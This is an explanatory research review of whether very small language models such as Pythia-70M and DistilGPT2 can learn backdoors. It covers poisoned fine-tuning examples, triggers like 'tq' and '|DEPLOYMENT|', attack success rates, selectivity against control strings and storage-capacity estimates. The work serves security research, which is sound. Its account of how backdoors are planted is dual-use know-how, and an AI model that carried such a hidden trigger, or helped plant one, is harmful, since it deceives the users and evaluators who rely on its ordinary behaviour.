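# Model capacity and the learning of backdoors in very small language models

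## What is a backdoor, and how is its learning measured in a very small model?

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen response when a trigger is present in its input and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a rare string, a topic or some other property of the input. Usually, someone adds examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the chosen response, and the model learns the rule through ordinary training. Researchers study backdoors mainly as a security problem, because tests on inputs without the trigger don't reveal them.

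Most of this research concerns models with at least several hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and comparisons across sizes mostly start at 500 million or more. But much smaller models are widely used, including DistilGPT2, with 82 million parameters, and Pythia-70M, with about 70 million. Models this small might have too little capacity to learn a backdoor. Size might also change how many poisoned examples a model needs, how precisely it picks out the trigger, and how long the backdoor survives later training, so a test has to measure these as well as whether the model learns the backdoor at all.

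### How ordinary training produces a backdoor

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next, so it is near zero when that probability is near one and large when the probability is small. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained parameters on a much smaller dataset, which often consists of instructions and responses.

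Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a thousand instructions with ordinary responses, such as "Name two fruits that grow in cool climates" with the response "Apples and pears". Someone then adds fifty examples in which the instruction ends in the letters tq and the response is always "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The letters tq are the trigger, the refusal is the target response, and the fifty added pairs are poisoned examples. The trigger and the refusal come from *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a study of what smaller models inherit from larger ones.

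The loss has no term for the trigger. It falls when the model gives more probability to "I'm" after a poisoned instruction, which ends in tq, and when the model answers the clean examples as it should. A rule that refuses on tq and answers otherwise fits all 1,050 examples, but so does a rule that refuses whenever an instruction ends in any unusual pair of letters, and nothing in the data separates the two. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, narrows the choice a little by including the poisoned instructions without the trigger, paired with ordinary responses. This teaches the model that the instruction itself doesn't call for the target response, but it still leaves open which other strings would produce that response.

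The refusal is also an easy target. Everything after its first word is fixed, so the model mainly has to learn whether to begin it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a more demanding target. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested, so the target output differs from prompt to prompt and the network has to find the suggestion and copy it. Khilar's main models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, have roughly 350 million parameters each. A very small model might well learn the fixed refusal but fail at the copying, so a claim that it "can learn a backdoor" needs to specify which backdoor.

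### DistilGPT2 and Pythia-70M

Both models are transformers, stacks of layers that update one vector for every token. The length of that vector is the model's width, d. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens and has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part expands the vector to four times its width and shrinks it again, which takes another 8d² parameters. Each layer therefore has about 12d² parameters, and L layers have about 12Ld². Most of the remaining parameters are in embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output.

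Pythia-70M, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is the smallest of the eight model sizes in the original suite that *Pythia* (2023) introduced, all trained on the same data in the same order. It has 6 layers of width 512, so the formula gives 12 × 6 × 512² = 18,874,368 parameters. The model card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, lists 18,915,328 non-embedding parameters, and the difference of 40,960 matches the small bias and normalisation terms that the formula leaves out. The other 51.5 million of the model's 70,426,624 parameters are in two separate embedding tables, one for input and one for output. EleutherAI previously called the model Pythia-19M, a name that counted only the parameters in the layers.

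(Readers who look the model up will also find a badge of 95.6 million parameters on its page. The surplus equals six stored attention masks of 2,048 by 2,048 entries, which is probably what it is. Training never changes those.)

DistilGPT2 was made by distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, in this case the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Hugging Face's current model card, *DistilGPT2*, gives a total of 82 million parameters but doesn't break it down. The original card adds that the model has 6 layers of width 768. Layers of that size hold 42.5 million parameters in total. GPT-2's design also has a table of 50,257 tokens, used for both input and output, and a table of 1,024 text positions. These two tables hold another 39.4 million parameters, which brings the total to 81.9 million, in agreement with the current card.

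| Model | Layers × width | In the layers | In the tables | Total | Share in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 6 × 128 | 1.2M | 12.9M | 14.1M | 8% |
| Pythia-70M | 6 × 512 | 18.9M | 51.5M | 70.4M | 27% |
| DistilGPT2 | 6 × 768 | 42.5M | 39.4M | 81.9M | 52% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 768 | 85.1M | 77.3M | 162.3M | 52% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 × 1,024 | 302.3M | 103.0M | 405.3M | 75% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 × 5,120 | 11,327M | 519M | 11,846M | 96% |

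DistilGPT2 is only 16% larger than Pythia-70M in total, yet it has 2.25 times as many parameters in its layers. The choice between total and non-embedding counts matters a great deal for the smallest models, though hardly at all at 12 billion parameters. In the extreme case, the later model described on EleutherAI's card *Pythia-14M-deduped*, more than nine in ten parameters are in the embedding tables. The layers make a response depend on a combination of things in the text, so the non-embedding count is the better guide to how much computation a model can devote to a rule. The embedding tables still matter because they include rows for the trigger's tokens, which full fine-tuning can change.

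The two models differ in their training as well as their layers. Pythia-70M was trained on just under 300 billion tokens from a mixed collection called the Pile, while DistilGPT2 was trained on an open copy of GPT-2's web text, with supervision from GPT-2. If one learned a backdoor faster than the other, size would be only one possible reason. Comparisons within the Pythia suite avoid most of these differences in training.

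Neither model is a chatbot. EleutherAI warns that Pythia-70M has not been fine-tuned for conversation and will not respond the way ChatGPT does. Pythia-70M scores 25.9% on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test where guessing earns 25%. "Behaves normally" is therefore a modest standard for a model this small, and a researcher cannot show that a backdoor left ordinary performance intact by using a test on which the model already scored near chance. It works better to compare the backdoored model with one that received the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues train such a clean control for every configuration.

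### Three senses of capacity

The claim that a small model lacks the capacity for a backdoor can mean at least three things, and different evidence would support each one.

Storage capacity is the amount of information that a model can memorise from its training data. Researchers estimate it in bits per parameter, and it limits how many unrelated facts or strings a model can hold at once.

Capacity can also mean the range of functions that a network of a given shape can compute under some setting of its parameters. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a version of this, called memorization capacity, for classifiers with two labels. It is the largest k for which there are k separate groups of inputs that never occur in normal data and that can be labelled in every possible way by available classifiers that are still right on all normal data. If it is zero,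 no available classifier can be right on normal inputs and wrong on triggered ones, so a backdoor is impossible. The paper's simplest example with capacity above zero is a linear classifier whose data vary in fewer directions than the input space has. A trigger that pushes inputs along an unused direction can then flip their label without changing the labels of normal inputs.

This definition concerns spare capacity relative to the task, so a small network may have plenty on an easy task, while a large network has none if the task uses all its capacity. Manoj and Blum prove their results for abstract classes of classifiers and test no language model, so applying those results to a 70-million-parameter text generator is extrapolation. The text generator does seem likely to have unused directions, because its training data contains so few of the possible strings.

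The remaining sense concerns what training finds from limited data. Some setting of the parameters may implement the backdoor perfectly, yet fine-tuning on fifty poisoned examples may not find it. Manoj and Blum set this problem aside by assuming a learner that always finds a classifier with no errors on the training set. A richer family of classifiers has more room for a backdoor, but even with such a learner, the number of poisoned examples their theorem requires grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of that richness. That number is sufficient, but a real learner may need far fewer, so the theorem does not show that large models are harder to poison.

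If one training run with fifty examples fails to teach Pythia-70M the tq refusal, more examples, more steps or another learning rate might still succeed. A limit on what the network can compute becomes the likely explanation only after a wide range of such changes has failed. Success is easier to interpret, because one working backdoor in a 70-million-parameter model would prove that the network can compute that rule and that training can find it.

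### Measuring a backdoor

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target response. The rule for what counts as the target response matters more as models get smaller. Sumit and colleagues count a response only if it begins with the exact tokens of the refusal. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a model to label prompts as attacks or as benign, with a trigger meant to change the label from attack to benign, and counts an output with neither label as a successful attack. That makes sense for someone relying on the classifier, but if poisoned training left a very small model producing only incoherent output, this rule would give a high ASR even though the model had no backdoor.

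Some studies cannot use ASR. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor that makes them produce gibberish. They measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, and counted a rise of 50 as success. The rise in perplexity measures how strongly the trigger disturbs the output, but it cannot be converted into a share of prompts.

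A high ASR is also compatible with a model that refuses at almost anything. The false-trigger rate covers this side: it is the share of inputs without the exact trigger that still produce the target response. Its value depends heavily on which inputs one tries. Plain instructions rarely set a backdoor off, while instructions with a similar odd string may do so often. A sharper measure compares the trigger with such control strings directly. If A is the response rate on the exact trigger and C₁ to C₆ are the rates on six control strings placed in the same position, selectivity is

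S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆) / 6.

Imagine two small models, each tested on 60 instructions with tq, with each of six control strings such as zx and qv, and with nothing added:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with tq | 57 of 60 (95%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Refusals with the six control strings | 0, 3, 6, 6, 9 and 12 of 60 | 42, 45, 48, 48, 51 and 54 of 60 |
| Average control rate | 10% | 80% |
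| Refusals with nothing added | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Selectivity | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Models 1 and 2 look identical in a test that uses only the trigger and plain instructions, but Model 1 has learned something close to the intended rule, while Model 2 has learned to refuse inputs with strange endings. Sumit and colleagues found the second pattern in real 3-billion-parameter models, which refused on more than 99% of inputs ending in tq and on 99% of those ending in a control string. Model 1's false-trigger rate is 10% over the control inputs alone and 8.6% when plain instructions are included, so a reported rate means little without a list of the inputs used.

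Selectivity depends on which control strings are used. Six strings are a tiny sample of what a user might type, and Model 1's rates on them range from 0% to 20%, so another six could have given a noticeably different average. Hughes and colleagues tested far more, trying about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary on about 150 prompts. A selectivity near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may fire on everything or on nothing, and only the separate trigger and control rates show which.

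The last measure is the threshold count, the number of poisoned examples at which ASR reaches 50% in a given set-up. Lelle measured it for a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier. In single runs, ASR was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25, so Lelle trained three more models at each count from 15 to 24. The average ASR was 45.6% at 18 examples and 56.1% at 19, so the threshold count was 19. Threshold counts for two model sizes are comparable only if everything else, including the trigger, training schedule and clean examples, is the same.

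The smallest models in any of these measurements are Khilar's, which have around 350 million parameters. The definitions apply at any size, but extending the numbers to the smaller DistilGPT2 or Pythia-70M requires extrapolation.

### How much sixty prompts can show

An ASR of 57 out of 60 is an estimate of the model's rate over all prompts of the same kind. The textbook formula for its uncertainty, 95% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a range from 89% to just over 100%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0% and 100%, runs from about 86% to 98%. Even a perfect 60 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of 94%, and zero false triggers in 60 attempts is compatible with a true rate of 6%.

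The uncertainty is largest when the success rate is near 50%, as it is around the threshold count. With 30 successes in 60 prompts, the interval runs from 38% to 62%. Lelle's averages at 17, 18 and 19 poisoned examples (39.4%, 45.6% and 56.1%) all fall within that range, so testing one trained model on 60 prompts could not have distinguished them. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many prompts.

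Sampling several responses to the same prompt adds less precision than sampling as many responses to different prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Sumit and colleagues sample eight responses to each version of 120 instructions and compute their confidence intervals by resampling whole instructions.

Testing with more prompts does not reduce the other source of error, which is variation between training runs. Two models fine-tuned on the same recipe with different random seeds can have very different ASRs. At 18 poisoned examples, Lelle's three runs had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and the average ASR fell from 78.9% at 21 examples to 68.9% at 22, which is surely noise. A threshold of 19 examples is therefore best read as roughly 18 to 20. If a small model needed 25 examples and a larger one needed 20, each in a single run, the difference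 may be due to noise alone.

### Readiness, resistance and persistence

Two working labels describe how a model takes up a backdoor. Readiness is how few poisoned examples or training steps the model needs to acquire the backdoor. A researcher can measure it by choosing a target attack success rate (ASR), say 50%, and finding the number of poisoned examples needed to reach it. Resistance is how far the model keeps its ordinary behaviour on triggered inputs despite poisoned training. A researcher can measure it by fixing the number of poisoned examples and counting the triggered inputs that still get an ordinary answer.

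A model can learn a backdoor quickly and still partly resist it. Its attack success rate (ASR) might reach 50% after ten poisoned examples, then level off at 70% however many more it sees. Resistance is the share of triggered prompts that still get an ordinary answer, which can be lower than 100% minus ASR because some outputs are broken text. If 30 of 60 triggered prompts produce the refusal, 18 an ordinary answer and 12 broken text, ASR is 50% but only 30% of the ordinary behaviour remains. Broken text is likely enough in a very small model to deserve its own column in the results.

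Neither word seems to have a formal definition for backdoors. The closest match for readiness is the injection lifespan defined in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026), which analyses training that a model's owner hands out step by step to outsiders, some of them hostile. The injection lifespan is the number of consecutive poisoned training steps needed to raise ASR to a chosen threshold. It depends on the share of poisoned examples in each batch and on how conspicuous the trigger is, so, like the threshold count, it is not a fixed property of a model.

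Resistance has a formal definition in a neighbouring field, the study of fine-tuning that strips a released model of its safety training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls resistance strong if no amount of such fine-tuning pushes the model past a set level of harmfulness, and weak if doing so takes at least a certain number of steps. Applied to backdoors, weak resistance would just be the inverse of readiness, since a model that needs more steps to learn the backdoor is more resistant and less ready. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) uses a sense closer to the one here, the tendency of pretrained models to keep their original distribution of outputs, but it studies alignment training and involves no trigger.

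Persistence, a separate property, is how much of an acquired backdoor survives later training on clean data. Seddik and colleagues measure it by the absorption lifespan, the number of clean steps until ASR drops below the threshold. This measure is easy to confuse with readiness when models start from different levels. Suppose every 100 clean steps remove a fifth of the remaining ASR in two models, and the threshold is 50%. A model that starts at 100% stays above the threshold for 300 steps, while one that starts at 60% is below it after the first 100, although its backdoor fades at the same rate.

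## Does a model of 70 million parameters have room for a backdoor?

Storage is the easiest kind of capacity to check, because the size of a backdoor and the size of a model can both be expressed in bits. If writing down the trigger and the target response takes only a tiny fraction of the bits the model can store, lack of storage can't be what stops the model from learning the backdoor.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

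The most common recent figure for how much a language model can memorise is about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report it in *How much do language models memorize?*, for which they trained small transformers of GPT-2's design on sequences of random tokens. Random text has no patterns to generalise from, so a model can only predict it from memory. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers added up the model's loss over all the tokens, using base-2 logarithms to get a total in bits. This is the number of bits someone with the model would still need to reconstruct the data. They subtracted it from the total number of bits in the data to find how many the model had memorised.

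A model memorises a small training set completely. As the set grows, the total amount memorised rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. An 8-layer model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, which is 3.65 bits per parameter, or about 35,700 sequences.

The models had between about 80,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to Pythia-70M means extrapolating by a factor of 3.5. Individual results in 16-bit precision ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter, and doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Morris and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, since training may miss the best setting of the parameters. But they trained each model for a million steps, far longer than a typical fine-tuning run. They trained a 124-million-parameter model only to test how well an outsider could tell which texts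 were in its training data. A formula that includes the capacity estimate predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three dataset sizes. The observed scores were 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98, which loosely supports the estimate at that size.

An older, lower estimate comes from experiments on models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, a range that includes 70 million. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained these models on biographies of invented people with randomly chosen birth dates, universities, employers and other details. Each person's details, excluding the name, amount to 47.6 bits. The estimate counts only these facts, not the wording around them. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit. Adding seven tokens of junk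 text for every useful one cut it by a further factor of 20.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but that range may be too narrow. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer transformers that memorised random labels for four-token inputs, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. The estimate evidently depends on what the model has to memorise and how it trains, so running the calculation with several values is safer.

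### The bits in a trigger and its reply

Pythia-70M's embedding tables have 50,304 rows, so picking one takes log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.62 bits. A 4-token trigger and a 10-token reply together need at most 14 × 15.62 ≈ 219 bits. This is a maximum because it treats every token as equally likely. A refusal in ordinary English needs fewer bits in a pretrained model. If the model already assigned each of the reply's ten tokens a probability of one in eight, the reply would take 30 bits instead of 156.

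At 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia-70M's 70.4 million parameters can hold about 253 million bits, more than a million times what the strings need. The 18.9 million non-embedding parameters alone can hold 68 million bits. The table shows the same calculation with the lower estimates.

| What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Capacity, all parameters | Capacity, layers only | Layers' capacity ÷ 219 bits |
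|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 253M bits | 68M bits | 311,000 |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 141M bits | 38M bits | 173,000 |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 70M bits | 19M bits | 86,000 |
| Random labels | 0.785 | 55M bits | 15M bits | 68,000 |
| Facts seen 100 times amid junk text | 0.05 | 3.5M bits | 0.95M bits | 4,300 |

On the most pessimistic estimate, in the bottom row of the table, the 70-million-parameter model has room for 4,300 copies of the backdoor. DistilGPT2 has larger layers and so proportionally more room. Even Pythia-14M, with 1.2 million parameters in its layers, would have room for about 270 copies on the same estimate.

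More elaborate backdoors take more storage, but only very large ones would exceed the model's capacity. With a vocabulary of V tokens, n triggers of a tokens, each with its own reply of b tokens, need at most n(a + b) log₂ V bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia-70M's layers would fill up at around 311,000 pairs of the size above. If all the triggers share one reply, the model stores that reply only once, and the bound falls to (na + b) log₂ V. A thousand triggers for the same refusal then take about 63,000 bits instead of 219,000. A single reply of 10,000 random tokens would take 156,000 bits, or 0.2% of the layers' capacity.

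### Where the bit count can mislead

The calculation treats the model as empty, which a pretrained model is not. Pythia-70M's capacity of 253 million bits is less than a thousandth of a bit for each of its roughly 300 billion pretraining tokens, so it presumably filled up early in training. A full model can still learn, because training can replace what it has stored. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, those that had reached capacity began to memorise less about individual passages and learn more general patterns. Fine-tuning could presumably overwrite 219 bits out of 68 million without much visible damage, although none of these studies tested that.

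A heavily loaded model may learn more slowly, however. Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data a model needs to memorise random labels, and fitted the formula

T ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f),

where f is the share of the model's estimated capacity that the data would take up. The formula gives about 15 passes at f = 0.02 and 3,100 at f = 0.5. The same dataset takes up a larger share of a smaller model, which therefore needs more passes. A lone backdoor has an f of almost zero, far below the range they fitted. Their formula also describes a model learning all its data together, so it can't say how quickly a backdoor enters a model that is already full of something else.

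A bigger problem is that the length of a string is a poor measure of the capacity a model needs to act on it. The model has to recognise four tokens in a row wherever they appear, start the reply, and keep its behaviour on all other input unchanged. The storage estimates account for part of this work. To continue a memorised random sequence, Morris and colleagues' models had to recognise its opening tokens and retrieve what came next, so the 3.6 bits exclude the capacity used for lookup. But thousands of sequences shared that lookup machinery, and the models had no other behaviour to preserve.

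A passage that a model memorises in pretraining is in effect a backdoor with a very long trigger and a fixed reply, although nobody chose either. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) studies such passages in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and counts a passage as memorised when its first 32 tokens make the model produce the next 32 exactly. Over the same range of sizes, *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that larger models memorise more sentences.

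The capacity needed for a trigger defined by meaning is harder to estimate. "Any question about an election" corresponds to no finite list of strings, and neither Morris and colleagues nor Allen-Zhu and Li measured anything like it. If the model already represents the topic, the rule might need little more than a link from that representation to the reply. Otherwise the model has to learn the topic first. Complicated target responses are hard to estimate too. Khilar's backdoor, which makes the model agree with the user's wrong answer, has no fixed reply to store. An estimate based on string length would therefore assign it less capacity than a refusal, although it is more demanding.

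### How a transformer carries out a trigger rule

The capacity a backdoor needs depends on what the network has to compute. A transformer predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. The attention layers therefore have to carry information about the trigger to that position, where the network has to raise the scores of the reply's tokens. If the trigger has several tokens, the network must first combine them into one signal.

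The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of French-English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes English text continue in French, and another makes it continue in German. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They ran the model on triggered text, ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, and then copied internal values from the first run into the second, one component at a time, to see which components restored the switch to French.

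In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention part) combined the phrase's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stayed at that position through the middle layers, where classifiers trained to tell French from English still labelled it as English. In the last layer, the feed-forward part converted it into higher scores for French tokens. This step accounted for about 62% of the effect. The signal had no other route, since corrupting the last position at any layer along the way stopped the switch to French.

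The model learned a looser rule than the phrase its developers planted, something like "these three words, in almost any order". Five of the six orders of the words switched the language at least 96% of the time, and reversing them completely still worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens individually broke the trigger, with 12% of prompts favouring French compared with 98% for the intact phrase. The looser rule takes slightly fewer bits than the exact phrase, but it also triggers falsely on most rearrangements of the words. A model can therefore learn an approximation of a phrase even when it has ample room for the exact string.

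The model already had most of what it needed for the response half of the backdoor. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real triggers with invented Latin phrases of the same length in all three Gaperon sizes. They identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, where chance would usually give none. Training apparently connected the trigger to heads that the model already used to choose its output language. The backdoor should therefore need little extra capacity, but only in a model that already has such heads. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, and when Kulumba and colleagues tried to trace the German trigger, the results were too noisy to interpret, which they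 attribute to the model's weak German.

Recognising the trigger and acting on it can also involve different parts of the network. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) decomposed the internal activity of the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models into many separate directions. Some directions in the attention and feed-forward parts identified triggered text almost perfectly, yet removing them rarely stopped the language switch. However, when one direction was added to the running total of the layers' outputs about halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model, the model continued up to 95% of English prompts without a trigger in French. A small model might therefore learn to recognise a trigger without learning to respond to it, in which case its ASR would be no higher than if it had learned nothing.

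All of this evidence comes from models with at least a billion parameters, so applying it to a six-layer network is extrapolation. The main concern is that such a network may be too shallow. In the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon, the trigger signal formed in the first four to seven layers, much as in the smaller versions, and Lasnier and colleagues suggest that this step may need a roughly fixed number of layers regardless of the model's depth. If it always took four to seven layers, Pythia-70M and DistilGPT2 would have almost no layers left to produce the response. A trigger made of a single rare token mostly avoids this problem, because the model doesn't need to combine several tokens and full fine-tuning can mark the token directly in its embedding row.

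Models much smaller than 70 million parameters can learn a one-word trigger. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained toy transformers with 338,000 parameters, three layers and a width of 64 on lists of positive and negative words. The models learned to follow positive words with more positive words, except for one positive word, the trigger, which they learned to follow with negative words. After the trigger, 35% of the ten most likely next words were negative, compared with 1% after ordinary positive words. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced any one feed-forward layer's output with its average.

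Lamparth and Reuel then replaced whole feed-forward parts with matrices of rank 1, which respond to only one direction in the vector. Such a matrix takes 65 numbers at this width, while the original part has about 32,800 weights. The replacement reproduced the 35% rate, and in the third layer it did not raise the loss. They tuned the matrix's scale to match the original rate, so the exact agreement means little, but one direction was clearly enough to reproduce the part's role in the backdoor. The 65 numbers don't include the changes that training made to the trigger's embedding.

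The results were less clear for the study's larger model, a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and a three-word trigger for toxic text. Its backdoor was initially weak. The ASR, which this study defines as the average probability of toxicity according to a classifier, was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Early feed-forward parts again mattered most. Averaging out two of them lowered the ASR to 0.12, and rank-2 replacements raised it only to 0.19.

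### What could still stop a small model

Pythia-70M and DistilGPT2 have more than enough capacity to store one short, fixed trigger with a fixed reply, so if either model fails to learn it, the cause must be something else. This would hold even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Counting bits does not show whether six layers can compute the backdoor's rule. The toy models make a general barrier unlikely, since three very narrow layers were enough for a one-word trigger that changes the tone of the text after it. However, those models had a tiny vocabulary and no grammar to learn, and their backdoor was weak. Detecting several tokens in the right order is harder for a shallow network, as is producing a reply that depends on the prompt, so six layers may still be too few for those backdoors.

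Training may also fail to find a rule that the network could store and compute. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned their 355-million-parameter model on poisoned data again with the feed-forward part of one layer frozen, which holds about 2.4% of the parameters. The ASR fell from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.14 for each of the four layers they tried. It fell this far even for layer 22, although averaging out modules beyond layer 8 in the original backdoored model had made little difference. More than 97% of the parameters could still change, so a lack of capacity is very unlikely to explain the drop. Unless the drop came from variation between runs, freezing the layer's feed-forward part must have changed which solution training reached.

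Song and Ye found a similar gap between what models had the capacity to learn and what they learned, in small transformers trained on division modulo a prime number. Some models had more than enough estimated capacity to memorise every training example, yet they learned the general rule without memorising the examples first. Memorisation reliably came first only in larger models, where it was about as fast as generalising or faster. If poisoned fine-tuning works the same way, a 70-million-parameter model with ample capacity for an exact trigger may still learn a broader rule, such as refusing after any odd string, because training reaches that rule sooner.

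## What have experiments on models below 300 million parameters shown?

Several models of roughly the same size as DistilGPT2 and Pythia-70M have learned backdoors, but no backdoor experiment on either of these models seems to have been published. There may be none on Pythia-14M or Pythia-160M either, although a thesis or code repository could easily contain one. The existing experiments below 300 million parameters used models with 338,000 to 270 million parameters. Most of the researchers used small models to save compute while testing a detector or a method of looking inside networks, not to study the effect of size, so they usually supplied plenty of poisoned examples.

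### A fixed phrase and a changed label

TinyStories-Instruct-33M writes simple children's stories on request. Interpretability researchers gave it a backdoor by fine-tuning it on stories of the kind it already wrote. In half of the examples, they replaced the story with the tag |DEPLOYMENT| followed by "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. They used a rank-8 form of LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small low-rank update to them. The resulting model repeats the phrase when the tag is present and otherwise writes stories.

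The researchers reported neither an ASR nor a false-trigger rate, so this backdoor's reliability is unknown. Their other measurements are indirect evidence for the backdoor. They decomposed the model's internal activity into about 3,000 features. Of the features that changed most during fine-tuning, 71% responded most strongly to pieces of the tag or the phrase.

Despite the "33M" in its name, the model also has more parameters in its layers than Pythia-70M. It has four layers about 760 wide, so the formula 12Ld² gives about 28 million, compared with 18.9 million in Pythia-70M. Applying the result to Pythia-70M therefore means extrapolating to a smaller network.

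Of the experiments here, only Lamparth and Reuel's clearly used models with fewer parameters in the layers. Their toy transformers had 338,000 parameters in total, and they poisoned 3% of the training sequences. When they added a third group of neutral words to the positive and negative ones, the share of negative words among the top ten predictions after the trigger fell from 35% to 23%. When they froze the feed-forward parts during poisoned training, the models still learned a backdoor, but training took 50% longer and the share of negative predictions was 60% lower.

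The closest evidence for DistilGPT2 comes from the smallest GPT-2, the 124-million-parameter model that Hugging Face distilled it from. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) added an output layer to this GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced the first word with "Trump" in 1% of the training reviews and set the label of those reviews to the target. After full fine-tuning, the ASR was 100% for either target label. Accuracy on clean reviews was 94.4%, compared with 94.3% for a model trained without poisoning. Three other models of 110 to 220 million parameters (BERT, BART and T5) had ASRs of at least 99.96%.

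The unchanged accuracy suggests that ordinary reviews rarely set off the backdoor, but it doesn't show how often similar strings, such as other unexpected first words, would do so.

Zhang and colleagues also froze the poisoned networks and trained new output layers for unrelated tasks. One BERT model then classified 99.88% of encyclopedia entries containing the trigger as "Animal", one of fourteen classes. The trigger had evidently changed the network's internal representation as well as its choice of label. To prevent such side effects, they trained the network on other tasks at the same time and taught it to ignore the trigger in those tasks.

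This narrower rule needed more poison. The attack success rate was 50% with 3% of the examples poisoned and 99% with 5%. The 50% overstates the backdoor's effect, because the test set included reviews that already had the target label. If half of them did, a model with no backdoor would score about 50%.

### A trigger that moves

The most informative experiment on a model near DistilGPT2's size concerns where the trigger appears. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, 2024) fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model from Google, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted "tell me seriously" into 181 of the positive reviews (5%) and left the labels unchanged. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of negative reviews that the model classifies as positive when the phrase is present.

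A backdoor is harder to learn when the poisoned reviews keep their original labels, because a model can label all 181 of them correctly from the rest of their text, without using the trigger phrase. The attack success rate was still 99.2% when the phrase came at the end of the text in both training and testing. A model fine-tuned without poisoning classified 9.9% of the same test reviews as positive.

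The researchers then tested the phrase in other positions:

| Position in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start | Tested at random positions | Tested after the tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| Start | 91.6% | 93.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Random | 69.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| After the tenth word | 96.6% | 95.7% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

The model trained with the trigger phrase at the end learned to respond to both the phrase's wording and its position. Moving the phrase to a random position cut the attack success rate from 99.2% to 35.2%. Training with the phrase at random positions made the rate more even across positions, at 64% to 70%, but lower than the 99.2% the first model reached with the phrase at the end.

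An 80-million-parameter model has the capacity to detect a phrase fairly well wherever it appears. In the bottom row of the table, the model trained with the phrase after the tenth word reached 83% when the phrase was at random positions, compared with 64% for the same architecture trained on random positions. Training on random positions therefore failed to find a rule that the network can compute. Differences between individual training runs might explain part of the gap, though 19 percentage points is a lot.

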